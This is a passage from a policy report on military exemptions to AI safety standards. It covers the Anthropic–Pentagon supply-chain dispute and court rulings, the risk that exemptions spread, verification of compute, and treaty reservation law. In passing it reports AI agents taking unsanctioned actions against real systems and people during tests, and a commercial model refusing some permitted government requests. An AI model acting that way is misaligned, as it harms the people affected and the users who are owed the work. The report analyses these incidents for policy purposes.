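| Ground | Urgent military need | Greater risk, an unacceptable impediment, or grave damage to security | The relationship is necessary for national security |
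| Longest term | None stated | One year, renewable | One year |
| Who must hear of it | Nobody outside the department under the directive itself, but a separate statute requires yearly reports to the congressional defence committees through 2029 | The national security adviser within three days, and the public once a year as a number | Two presidential assistants within 30 days |

Under the framework, an agency needed a waiver to skip a safety practice, whereas under the memorandum it needs one to keep buying from a company whose restrictions the government rejects. The memorandum's waiver still expires within a year, but the directive sets no time limit on the waiver for autonomous weapons.

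### The defence bill for 2027

A president can revoke a framework with one sentence, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. Congress can make such rules harder to remove by writing them into law. On 10 June 2026, five days after Trump signed the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence policy bill for fiscal year 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft's AI provisions.

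The draft would write the directive's review process into law and specify criteria for testing. It also tries to clarify "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has never been clearly defined. Systems would have to let a human supervise, intervene in or terminate their operation, have a fail-safe that permits manual control, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. A new repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft also forbids using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have prohibited.

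The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons. The Republican majority accepted the text, most of which came from a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. That suggests the idea of minimum standards set by law has support in both parties. Enforcement is the weak point, because the draft relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to decide whether systems work as expected, and the Pentagon's own budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

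The bill was still unfinished in late October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include robust guardrails in it. If the statute carries over the Deputy Secretary's waiver unchanged, the review will have a firmer legal basis, but the Deputy Secretary will still be able to waive it on the same terms. Adding a time limit and requiring notice to the armed services committees within days of each waiver, instead of once a year, would be a small change that fixes most of the waiver's flaws.

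### When the rule belongs to the supplier

A company set the restrictions that caused the most trouble in 2026. The fullest public account of the facts is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Neither side disputes that account, except where the court notes otherwise.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic agreed to looser terms for them than for its ordinary customers, allowing uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. In this report's terms, it had tailored its standard to military needs. The terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these written prohibitions and could not directly see what the Department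 of Defense did with the model. The department didn't treat the prohibitions as a security problem at the time, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace all its usage limits with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits and kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memorandum in which he instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

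Negotiations continued by email for weeks. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said he would declare the company a supply-chain risk unless it accepted by 5:00 p.m. on 27 February. Congress created that label for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage or spy on government systems. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. Formal designations followed in early March.

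Two courts became involved because the government used two statutes. According to Lawfare, Anthropic challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 in a trial court in California, while claims under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 belong in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

### The government's case

The government's best argument is that elected officials and their appointees should decide how the military uses AI. Voters choose the president, the president appoints the secretary, and both answer to Congress and the courts, while Anthropic is an unelected company. If a company's contract forbids a military use that Congress has left lawful, the company is making national defence policy. Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier would hold a veto over his department.

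Supplier restrictions also raise a practical problem. "Mass surveillance" and "autonomous warfare" are not precisely defined, and an officer in the middle of an operation can't stop to ask a company's lawyers what they cover. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes this argument on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration. He argues that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that it creates operational uncertainty if missions depend on its product and it reserves control over lawful uses. The government's lawyers pointed to a 2025 incident in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The company worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the California court gave the episode little weight, but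 a similar refusal on a battlefield would be serious.

The designation also required showing that the company might sabotage its product. The argument was that nobody can see inside a large language model. Judge Neomi Rao called such a model "a fundamental black box" at the oral argument in Washington in May, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A government that can't inspect the product has to rely on the people who train it, and officials said they no longer trusted those people.

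### Anthropic's case

Anthropic conceded much of this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he argued that a manufacturer knows where its product fails. In the company's judgement, Claude was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets alone, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic objected that AI changes what a government can learn about its citizens "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

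The company added that the department could easily solve the problem by buying from another supplier. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the department off Claude. He also said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But Freedberg (2026) writes in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* that in February the company questioned the reported use of Claude in planning operations against Venezuela and Iran. Officials who already suspected the company of wanting a veto may have mistaken those questions for objections.

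The justification for Anthropic's limit on weapons depends on how reliable current models are, so it would weaken as models improve, while the limit on surveillance would, if anything, become more important. The company also had no means of detecting a breach of either limit.

### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on nearly every claim. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process, and that its designation was arbitrary and did not fit the statute. Little remained of the sabotage theory by then. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and no longer relied on the idea that Anthropic had a back door into deployed systems. Officials had also acted as though they didn't believe the theory. They had threatened to declare the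 company essential to national security days before they called it a danger, and they kept negotiating with it afterwards.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way, by two votes to one, in case No. 26-1049. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology and had not exceeded any limit set by the statute or the Constitution. In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation because it considered judicial management of military AI supplies "during an active military conflict" clearly worse than possible financial harm to one company.

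Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic met the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice by the company. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

The two rulings concern different statutes, so the later one does not overturn the earlier one. Judge Lin's ruling is more persuasive on the facts because it deals directly with the gap between what officials said and what they did. But neither ruling helps a supplier who wants to keep a safety rule in a government contract. Judge Lin accepted that the department may choose whichever AI vendor it likes, but objected to the punishment. A company that keeps its standard can therefore still lose the contract, and under the D.C. Circuit's ruling it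 may also be excluded from other contractors' defence work.

Other suppliers seem to have been more accommodating. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many vendors who had never raised such concerns, and Freedberg reports that the department began switching to their models. If officials have followed the January instruction, every company that has signed a new AI contract with the department since then has accepted some version of "any lawful use". However, at least one agency, the National Security Agency, was reportedly using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, while the government fought the company in court. Freedberg interprets the June memorandum's waiver as allowing for such use.

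### What "lawful" leaves in place

A contract that permits any lawful use still prohibits illegal ones. How much protection that gives depends on the use, and Anthropic's two limits are a good test because they cover areas where American law sets few restrictions.

For autonomous weapons, the law of armed conflict still governs targeting, but not the reliability of the software. The detailed safeguards are in Directive 3000.09, the department's own policy, which it can rewrite or waive. A supplier that relies on a clause requiring "lawful" use therefore relies partly on a rule its customer controls. The customer's lawyers are also the first to judge what is lawful, often in secret, so the clause works rather like a self-judging exception until someone manages to bring a case.

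The problem is clearer with surveillance. Suppose an agency lawfully holds a person's travel records, purchase records and a large collection of public posts. A human analyst might need a week to turn these into a profile of that person, but a model could do it for millions of people. The law may do little to restrict combining such records, because lawmakers assumed nobody had the time. The June memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which adds no protection if combining them is lawful. Anthropic's own limit was also narrow and protected only Americans, so an ally's citizens had no more protection under the company's terms than under the clause meant to replace them.

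"Lawful" also means different things in different countries, which matters once allies use the same models. Within one country, however, the clause is useful because new legal requirements apply under every existing contract. If Congress passes the Senate committee's provisions, lawful use will require human supervision, a means of termination and the senior review, without any supplier having to negotiate for them.

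## How could one adopter's exemption weaken the standard for the others?

Suppose one state exempts its targeting system from independent testing while its partners keep testing theirs. The partners' systems are as safe as before, so the exemption damages the standard as a whole only if its effects spread. The partners might copy the exemption or lose faith in the agreement. Inspectors might lose the ability to check work that the standard still covers. Civilian and military users might share a flawed model, or engineers might gradually come to accept worse performance everywhere. The evidence for these effects is uneven, and for AI most of it is indirect.

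### Copying and lost trust

Governments can copy another country's exemption without any ill will. Once one government has exempted its armed forces, defence officials elsewhere can ask why their own engineers should still wait for an outside tester. With chemical weapons, other states copied exemptions that the United States had given itself.

The similarity between AI exclusions is weak evidence that governments copy each other. Schwab and colleagues report that carve-outs for defence and national security recur across the twenty jurisdictions they mapped, but governments with the same worries would write the same clause independently, and limits on legal competence explain part of the pattern in Europe. Better evidence would be a case where a government drafted a rule for its own forces and dropped it after an ally adopted an exemption. A mapping of published rules can't show that, because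 it records what governments enacted and not why.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) addresses motives more directly. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race, and traces it in both Washington and Beijing. Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2025 that the United States would beat China through innovation and warned against "European-style regulations". China's 2023 rules on generative AI dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement, although they kept security assessments and strict content controls. Abiri concedes that the evidence on Chinese motives is circumstantial, because officials there deliberate in private. The examples are also only indirect evidence about exemption clauses, because they concern regulation in general, and a government could loosen its commercial rules to help its companies while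 leaving its military rules alone.

An exemption can also weaken the standard by reducing trust, even if the other adopters don't want exemptions themselves. If state A exempts targeting systems it needs "urgently" and doesn't disclose how many it has exempted, state B's planners can't tell whether the number is one or forty, so they prepare for forty. B may then leave the agreement or exempt its own systems, even if A exempted only one.

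*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same concern, that states may be unwilling to limit their own advanced AI if they cannot trust others to do likewise, since one-sided restraint could put them at a disadvantage. It adds that American and Chinese lawmakers both appear to have backed away from stricter proposals for fear of falling behind. The Dutch defence minister's remark at A Coruña about a prisoner's dilemma fits this account. It is much less clear how much an exemption clause adds to the problem, because governments that distrust each other this much would also be wary of a treaty with no exemptions.

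The advantage a state gains from an exemption may also be brief. Abiri cites figures from 2025 in which the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If a rival can match an exempt capability that quickly, both sides end up with an untested system and neither has an advantage.

### What inspectors can no longer check

Almost no inspectors check compliance with international AI standards yet. If states ever appoint them, a military exemption could also interfere with inspections of civilian work.

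According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors must check that the declared uses of large amounts of computing power follow the rules, and they must also rule out undeclared uses. To rule those out, they have to account for all the work done in known data centres and look for hidden ones. One proposed method is to measure a data centre's power use, estimate from that how much computing took place, and compare the estimate with what the operator declared.

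A defence exemption can make the rule for civilian AI harder to enforce. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 AI chips and its operator declares civilian work that accounts for 7,000 of them. Without the exemption, the 3,000 unexplained chips would be evidence of a violation. If defence work is exempt, the operator can say those chips are used for secret military work, and inspectors cannot tell whether that is true or whether the company is training a prohibited civilian model.

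Arms inspectors solved a similar problem with missiles. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads emitted. Nuclear safeguards likewise have procedures for material that a state has exempted from inspection. AI has no comparable test. Researchers can partly reverse-engineer how a model works, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods do not yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

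Baker and colleagues outline six largely independent ways to verify compliance, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. Some of the technical methods are meant to confirm facts about a model without exposing it, so a government might one day be able to prove that a secret workload is within an agreed limit. Many of these tools do not exist yet or remain untested against a determined cheat. Until they work, a standard with both inspections and a broad military exemption would have a serious gap.

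Secrecy causes a milder version of the problem even where nobody inspects. Schwab and colleagues left defence and national security out of their study. For civilian AI, they could record an absence of rules as a finding. They searched South Africa's statutes, guidance and strategies, had an expert check the result, and found nothing that met their criteria. They could not do this for defence because governments often do not publish military rules, and outsiders cannot distinguish a secret rule from no rule. The exclusion is therefore not evidence of how carefully armies test their systems. But a treaty partner without inside information is in the same position as the researchers, so it cannot credit a state for excellent secret testing or blame one for doing none.

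Civilian AI is not very transparent either. Fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions that Schwab and colleagues found require anyone to share the result with a named authority. Military work adds classification to company secrecy, and Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that this combination shields AI systems from independent scrutiny.

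### When civilians and soldiers use the same model

Exempting one AI system from a safety standard can affect others built on the same model, because developers set a model's capabilities in training and every system built on it inherits them. One country's untested tank, by contrast, does not make its neighbour's tank less reliable. Fujimoto and Benz point out that defence contractors have partnered with leading AI companies to build on their most advanced models. Anthropic's Claude has had both military and civilian users.

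The most plausible harm is lost information about faults. Schwab and colleagues recount that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two developers published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned actions against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. Other users could learn from these accounts because the testers published them. If a similar fault first appeared in an exempt military system, classification might well prevent a hospital that relied on the same model from learning about it. Requiring exempt users to report faults to the developer, even in secret, would prevent much of this harm and leave the rest of the exemption intact.

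Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the lack of separation between commercial and military models also gives attackers new ways into defence systems, since someone who tampers with the data or parameters of a commercial model may affect the military version too. An army that exempts itself from civilian rules therefore still has an interest in how strict those rules are.

Whether a military exemption makes the shared model itself less safe depends on what the standard requires developers to change. Schwab and colleagues set out two views of how EU rules affect companies elsewhere. On one view, a company can sell an identical model everywhere and vary only the accompanying documents, such as risk assessments. An exemption would then remove the documents without changing the model. On the other view, the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself,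 and making a different version for each market costs more than following the code everywhere. An exempt army might then get the safer model anyway, so sharing a model can limit the damage from an exemption as well as spread it. The army could still pay for a special version. A customer the size of the Pentagon could probably afford one, but smaller forces might not bother.

### Lower thresholds becoming normal

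Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute worry most about what counts as safe enough. A risk threshold is the level of risk above which engineers must act. Industries with dangerous equipment often express thresholds as safety integrity levels. A safety function may fail at most once in 1,000 demands at level 3, but as often as once in ten at level 1. If an army urgently needed an AI system and accepted a stop function at level 1, the system's maker could later offer it to a power company or a police force and cite its military service as evidence that it works.

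Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and some safety organisations use fear of an arms race to justify weaker evidence of safety. These groups offer general benchmarks or "red-teaming" (probing a model for harmful outputs), whereas traditional engineers would test a system for one specific use in realistic conditions. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that if the military accepts such evidence, it may set a precedent for policing, energy and border control.

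They argue this case but do not measure any fall in civilian standards. As evidence that military and civilian standards are linked, they cite a 2018 presentation on NATO's use of civil standards, which is an example of civilian practice entering armed forces. Influence may well run both ways, but the presentation is poor evidence that military practice weakens civilian standards. Legislation can also stop a military exemption from carrying over to civilian use, as the EU's AI Act does for police who borrow military software.

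They also regard traditional military safety engineering as demanding and want defence departments to keep it, which complicates the usual picture of a lax military and a strict civilian world. If they are right, an exemption from a civilian AI standard does little harm as long as the older military standard still applies. The danger is that neither standard applies, which might happen if officials decide that an AI model is too new for the military standard and too secret for the civilian one.

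### What an exemption can buy

The main argument for exemptions is that they bring in states that would otherwise stay out. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a treaty among China and the NATO members that caps the computing power used to train a model. It assumes that the parties cannot physically halt each other's AI development, so a government that breaks the treaty mostly risks its reputation. Governments would probably prefer an agreement with a way out, because their assessment of AI may change quickly. They are also more likely to violate an agreement that preserves too little of their sovereignty.

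Finke discusses how a treaty ends or loosens, not exemptions within it, but the same reasoning applies. Partners at least know where the standard stops when an exemption is announced, whereas after a secret breach they keep relying on a promise that has been broken. Still, allowing an exemption does not guarantee that countries will join, as the Council of Europe convention's single ratification shows.

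Political scientists have long debated whether an agreement can have both many members and demanding rules. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) measures an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. It cautions against taking much comfort from governments' compliance with most treaties, because governments tend to choose treaties that ask little of them.

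In one illustration, two countries each charge tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent will hold if each side can threaten to retaliate for two periods. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Retaliation in kind suits AI safety rules even less well, because answering one exemption with another adds a second untested system.

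One response is to admit only states that will rarely want to cheat, and hold them to strict rules. Downs and colleagues raise this possibility, but on whether states must choose between wide membership and deep cooperation, they say "We do not know." They are more definite about the danger of weakening the rules to gain members. The Mediterranean Plan, an agreement against pollution, won consensus by dropping every meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution increased. An AI standard that exempted the most dangerous uses to please everyone could fail in the same way.

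Gilligan (2004) argues in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that the trade-off arises only if every member must adopt the same policy. If a treaty can set different limits for different states, admitting a reluctant state need not weaken what the others do. In his numerical example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. Each state wants the others to emit nothing. One of the four proposes a treaty and offers every other state just enough to make it sign and comply.

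| Emissions | No treaty | Treaty without the fifth state | Treaty with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 1 | 0.465 | 0.514 |
| Each of the three other keen states | 1 | 0.333 | 0.11 |
| Reluctant fifth state | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.465 | 2.182 |

The fifth state gets much easier terms and cuts its emissions by only a third. The three other keen states value that cut enough to accept far deeper cuts of their own. Total pollution is 37 percent lower than if they left the fifth state out.

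This is a good argument for giving a reluctant military power easier obligations, such as testing by an independent office inside its defence ministry. It is a much weaker argument for a complete exemption, because Gilligan's fifth state still does something for the others. The model also assumes that every invited state must agree to the treaty. The fifth state would be better off outside it, benefiting from the others' cuts without contributing, and signs only because its refusal would block the treaty. A leading AI power faces no such pressure if the others can go ahead without it.

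Later research suggests that the trade-off between breadth and depth varies with the agreement. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that large groups of states face it in their initial trade agreements, because their preferences differ more, but expect it to be absent in follow-up ones. If AI is similar, an exemption may be most useful in a first agreement and harder to justify in later ones. Bernauer and colleagues, who tested for the trade-off in a large set of international agreements, object to treating depth as a single scale. An AI standard could, for instance, set strict rules for testing and weak ones for inspection, and a government might accept the testing rules but refuse the inspection rules.

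### A numerical illustration

The effect of an exemption depends heavily on whether other adopters copy it. Suppose two leading states each carry out 30 percent of the world's risky AI activity, and eight others carry out 5 percent each. A standard removes 80 percent of the risk from the activity it covers. The two leaders will join only if they get an exemption, while the other eight will join either way.

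With no exemption, the standard covers only the eight states' 40 percent of activity, and it removes 80 percent of that, or 32 percent of all risk. With an exemption, all ten join. Let x be the share of its activity that a state exempts. If only the leaders exempt anything, the standard removes

32% + 48% × (1 − x)

of all risk. The 48 percent is what it would remove from the leaders' activity if they exempted nothing. If all ten states exempt the same share, it removes

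80% × (1 − x).

| Share exempted (x) | Risk removed if only the leaders exempt | Risk removed if all ten exempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 25% | 68% | 60% |
| 50% | 56% | 40% |
| 60% | 51.2% | 32% |
| 75% | 44% | 20% |
| 100% | 32% | 0% |

As long as the other eight don't copy the leaders, the outcome can't be worse than 32 percent, even if the leaders exempt everything. If all ten exempt the same share, the standard does worse than the smaller agreement once that share passes 60 percent.

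The eight might copy the exemption only in part. If the leaders exempt a share x of their activity and the eight exempt a share y of theirs, the exemption is still worthwhile as long as y is less than 1.5 × (1 − x). When the leaders exempt 80 percent, the eight can exempt up to 30 percent before the larger agreement becomes worse than the smaller one. When the leaders exempt everything, any copying makes it worse. When they exempt less than a third, the larger agreement is still better even if the eight exempt all their activity. Negotiators who can't prevent copying should therefore try hard to keep the leaders' exemption small.

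The calculation leaves out lost trust. Each of the eight contributes 4 percentage points to the total. If the leaders exempt 90 percent of their activity, the standard removes 36.8 percent of all risk. If two of the eight then lose trust and quit, the figure falls to 28.8 percent, a drop large enough to erase the gain from including the leaders.

It also assumes that the standard works equally well on covered activity with or without exemptions, which the problems with inspection and shared models make doubtful. If the leaders exempt half their activity, the standard covers 70 percent of the total and has to remove at least 46 percent of the covered risk to match the smaller agreement. Exemptions could therefore weaken it considerably before it did worse than that agreement. If the leaders exempt everything, any loss of effectiveness leaves the world worse off than under the smaller agreement.

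The exempt share, x, is also hard to measure because it is a share of risk, not of systems. If a government exempts a tenth of its AI systems and those are the ones that select targets, they may carry much more than a tenth of the risk.

Finally, using percentages assumes that risks add up. That is reasonable for mistaken strikes, where halving the number of untested systems would probably reduce deaths. It is a poor assumption for a danger that a single failure could cause, such as the theft of a model that can help design a biological weapon. If the leaders' exempt systems include that model, the other eight states would get little protection from their own strict compliance.

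## When is a treaty reservation invalid, and do objections work?

Treaty reservations have the longest public record of any kind of override, and lawyers have argued since 1951 over which ones are invalid. Most of that record comes from human rights treaties, though, and only some of its lessons apply to weapons or software.

### From unanimity to "object and purpose"

In the early twentieth century, a state could usually join a multilateral treaty with a reservation only if every other party accepted it. The League of Nations followed this practice from 1927, and the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the official records of many treaties, inherited it. The reasoning came from contract law, where one party can't rewrite a clause that everyone has agreed to. Unanimity kept the text uniform, but it let any party block a newcomer that wanted different terms. States in the Americas had a looser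 practice that let a reserving state join even if others objected.

The Genocide Convention of 1948 has no article on reservations. In December 1949 the Soviet Union, Byelorussia and Ukraine signed it with reservations, chiefly to Article IX, under which the International Court of Justice hears disputes about the convention. Other governments objected, and the UN General Assembly asked the court whether a state could be a party while keeping a reservation that others had objected to.

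In its *Advisory Opinion of 28 May 1951*, the International Court of Justice held by seven votes to five that a reserving state could be a party to the Genocide Convention, despite objections, if its reservation was compatible with the convention's object and purpose. The judges reasoned that a right to make any reservation at all could defeat the convention's purpose, while a unanimity rule would let one government exclude another over a minor reservation. Their reasons were specific to this convention, because its drafters wanted as many members as possible and the parties had no interests of their own to trade, so there was no "perfect contractual balance" to protect. But the judges also thought the drafters could not have meant to sacrifice the convention's object to "a vain desire to secure as many participants as possible".

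The test's weakness was that the court left each party to judge a reservation "individually and from its own standpoint", so one government could regard a state as a party to the treaty while another did not. The court conceded that this had real disadvantages, which an article on reservations could have avoided. Four of the dissenting judges doubted that governments would agree on what the treaty's object was. It plainly included the ban on genocide, but governments could disagree about whether it included the articles on enforcement.

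The court has since leaned towards the view that enforcement clauses are not part of a treaty's core. In 2006 it held that Rwanda's reservation to Article IX was compatible with the convention, because it affected only the court's jurisdiction and left the duty not to commit genocide intact. In May 2025 it dropped Sudan's case against the United Arab Emirates because the UAE had made the same kind of reservation. The University of Birmingham's *From Rwanda to Sudan* treats the matter as less settled and starts from the role that Article IX plays in achieving the convention's purpose. If enforcement clauses are not part of the core of a shared AI standard, a state could accept the testing rule from the targeting example in full and still reserve against any outside body checking its compliance.

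### The Vienna Convention's rules

Articles 19 to 23 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) turned the court's test into a general rule. Article 19 bars a reservation if the treaty forbids it, if the treaty permits only certain other reservations, or if it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The convention does not define "object and purpose" or name anyone to apply the test. The International Law Commission tried to clarify the phrase in its 2011 guide, under which a reservation is incompatible if it affects an essential element of the treaty in a way that impairs the treaty's reason for existing. This describes a standard's core reasonably well, but governments must still decide which elements are essential.

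Article 20 covers how the other parties respond to a reservation. If a treaty is among a limited number of states, and applying the whole text among all of them was an essential condition of their consent, every party must accept the reservation. A small group of leading AI powers could rely on this rule. For most other treaties, the reserving state becomes a party as soon as one other party accepts its reservation. A party that raises no objection within twelve months of being notified, or by the date it joins the treaty if that is later, counts as having accepted. A state can therefore accept a reservation by default because its foreign ministry lacked the time or staff to reply, or wanted to avoid giving offence.

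Article 21 sets out the effects of reservations and objections. If state A joins the targeting agreement with a valid reservation assigning the testing to its defence ministry's own test centre, its partners can respond in different ways.

| Partner's response | What applies between A and that partner |
|---|---|
| B says nothing for twelve months | The stop rule, and a testing rule that allows in-house tests |
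| C objects but does not oppose treaty relations with A | The stop rule, but no testing rule on the point A reserved |
| D objects and refuses treaty relations with A | Nothing, so D also loses A's promise on the stop rule |

C's objection leaves A with fewer duties towards C than towards B, which stayed silent, and that seems perverse. C cannot hold A to independent testing, because A never agreed to it, or to in-house testing, because C rejected that promise. If A had excluded the testing rule entirely, objecting and staying silent would have had almost the same legal effect. Pellet and Müller insist in *Reservations to Treaties* that an objection is "definitely not an acceptance", and they are formally right, because C has refused its consent. But an objection to a valid reservation can't restore the original rule, so its practical value is the pressure it puts on A.

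The last two articles set out procedures that favour fewer reservations. A state may withdraw its reservation at any time without anyone's consent. If it makes a reservation when signing a treaty that needs ratification, it must confirm the reservation when it ratifies, which gives its partners a second chance to persuade it to drop the reservation.

### Why reciprocity bites in some treaties

A valid reservation is normally reciprocal, so if state A exempts itself from a rule, state B may claim the same exemption in its dealings with A. Whether this deters A depends on whether B has any use for the exemption.

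Suppose three neighbouring states, A, B and C, agree by treaty to keep missiles at least 100 kilometres from their shared borders, but A reserves the right to station twenty launchers near its border with B. Reciprocity then allows B to station twenty launchers on its own side, and A may well decide that it was safer without the reservation. C is not affected, because A and B must both still keep their missiles 100 kilometres from its borders. Reciprocity works here because each pair of states can have different terms and because B wants the same exemption as A.

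A reservation to a human rights treaty gives the other parties no useful exemption in return. When the United States reserved the right to execute people for crimes they had committed as minors, Sweden gained nothing. It did not want to execute juvenile offenders, and it owed its duty to the people under its jurisdiction and to all the other parties. The International Law Commission accepts in its guide that reservations do not reduce the other parties' obligations where the nature of the obligation rules out reciprocity.

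An AI standard would probably contain both kinds of provision. A duty to share reports of system failures is easy to divide, since B can stop sending reports to A and continue sending them to C. A cap on the computing power used to train a model is harder to divide. B can't exceed the cap towards A alone, so if it matched A's extra capacity, C would lose the cap's protection too. The testing and stop rules are closest to human rights duties. They mainly protect the soldiers who use a system and the civilians near its targets, and B can't stop testing its system in relation to A alone. A state that reserves against the testing rule would therefore lose almost nothing, unless the drafters let the other states withhold test data and failure reports from it.

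### What happens to an invalid reservation?

The Vienna Convention does not make clear what happens when a state ratifies a treaty with a reservation that Article 19 forbids. The state might be outside the treaty, a party to everything except the reserved provision, or a party to the whole text without its reservation. Lawyers call the last option severance, because it cuts off the reservation and leaves the state's consent to the treaty in place.

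The European Court of Human Rights severed an invalid reservation in *Belilos v. Switzerland* (1988). A police board in Lausanne had fined a student, Marlène Belilos, for joining an unauthorised demonstration. The board was a single municipal official, and no court could fully re-examine the facts. Switzerland relied on its interpretive declaration to the European Convention on Human Rights, under which the right to a fair trial required only "ultimate control" by the judiciary. The judges treated the declaration as a reservation and found it invalid because it was too vague and lacked the summary of the relevant Swiss laws that the convention requires. They then held Switzerland to the full right to a fair trial, because it regarded itself as a party whether or not the declaration was valid. The ruling was unpopular in Switzerland, and a proposal to consider leaving the convention narrowly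 failed in the upper house.

*Loizidou v. Turkey* (1995) was a harder case because Turkey had clearly cared about its limits. It had accepted individual complaints and the court's jurisdiction only for events on Turkish territory. Titina Loizidou, a Greek Cypriot, complained that Turkish forces kept her from her land in northern Cyprus. The court struck out the territorial limit but kept Turkey's acceptance, and Turkey paid her compensation in 2003. Several governments had protested when Turkey announced the limit. The protests did not change Turkey's position at the time, but they helped to defeat the limit years later because the judges concluded from them that Turkey had known it was taking a risk.

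The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, tried to extend this approach worldwide. By November 1994, 46 of the covenant's 127 parties had entered 150 reservations, according to the committee's *CCPR General Comment No. 24* (1994). The committee listed rights that no state could reserve against, including freedom from slavery and torture and the protection of children and pregnant women from execution. It considered reciprocity out of place in a human rights treaty and state objections too inconsistent to be a reliable guide, so it claimed the role of judging reservations itself. It said an unacceptable reservation would normally be severable, leaving the state bound by the covenant without the benefit of the reservation.

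The United States and the United Kingdom replied in 1995 and France in 1996. The United States argued that its reservations were an integral part of its consent, so nobody could strike them out and still hold it to the covenant. It also denied that the committee's interpretations could bind states. The United Kingdom was more conciliatory, but it too rejected severance and concluded that a state whose reservation was fundamentally incompatible with the treaty would not be a party at all. France agreed that such a state would not be a party.

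Both sides were arguing about what a state has agreed to. Severance assumes that the state values membership more than its reservation. That was a reasonable guess about Switzerland but is a poor one about a government whose parliament approved a treaty only on conditions. But if an invalid reservation voids a ratification, as the three governments argued, the United States might not be a party to the covenant, which none of the states that objected to its reservations wanted.

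A state may leave a treaty altogether after its reservation is found invalid. In 1998 Trinidad and Tobago left the protocol that allows individuals to complain to the Human Rights Committee, then rejoined with a reservation that excluded complaints from prisoners under sentence of death. In 1999 the committee found the reservation invalid and agreed to consider a complaint from one such prisoner, Rawle Kennedy. The government left the protocol completely the following year, so the country's other residents lost their right to complain as well.

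The International Law Commission took up the subject in 1993, according to its summary *Reservations to treaties*, and looked for a compromise in its 2011 guide. The default is severance, which means that an invalid reservation has no legal effect and the state is a party to the treaty without it. This default doesn't apply if the state has expressed a contrary intention or one is otherwise established. The state may also declare at any time that it does not intend to be bound without the reservation, but if a monitoring body has found the reservation invalid, the state should make any such declaration within twelve months.

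| Position | Who has held it | If A's reservation to the testing rule is invalid |
|---|---|---|
| The state is not a party | The International Court of Justice in 1951, and broadly France, the UK and the US in the 1990s | Neither the testing rule nor the stop rule binds A |
| The state is a party except for the reserved provision | Many governments in practice | Only the stop rule binds A |
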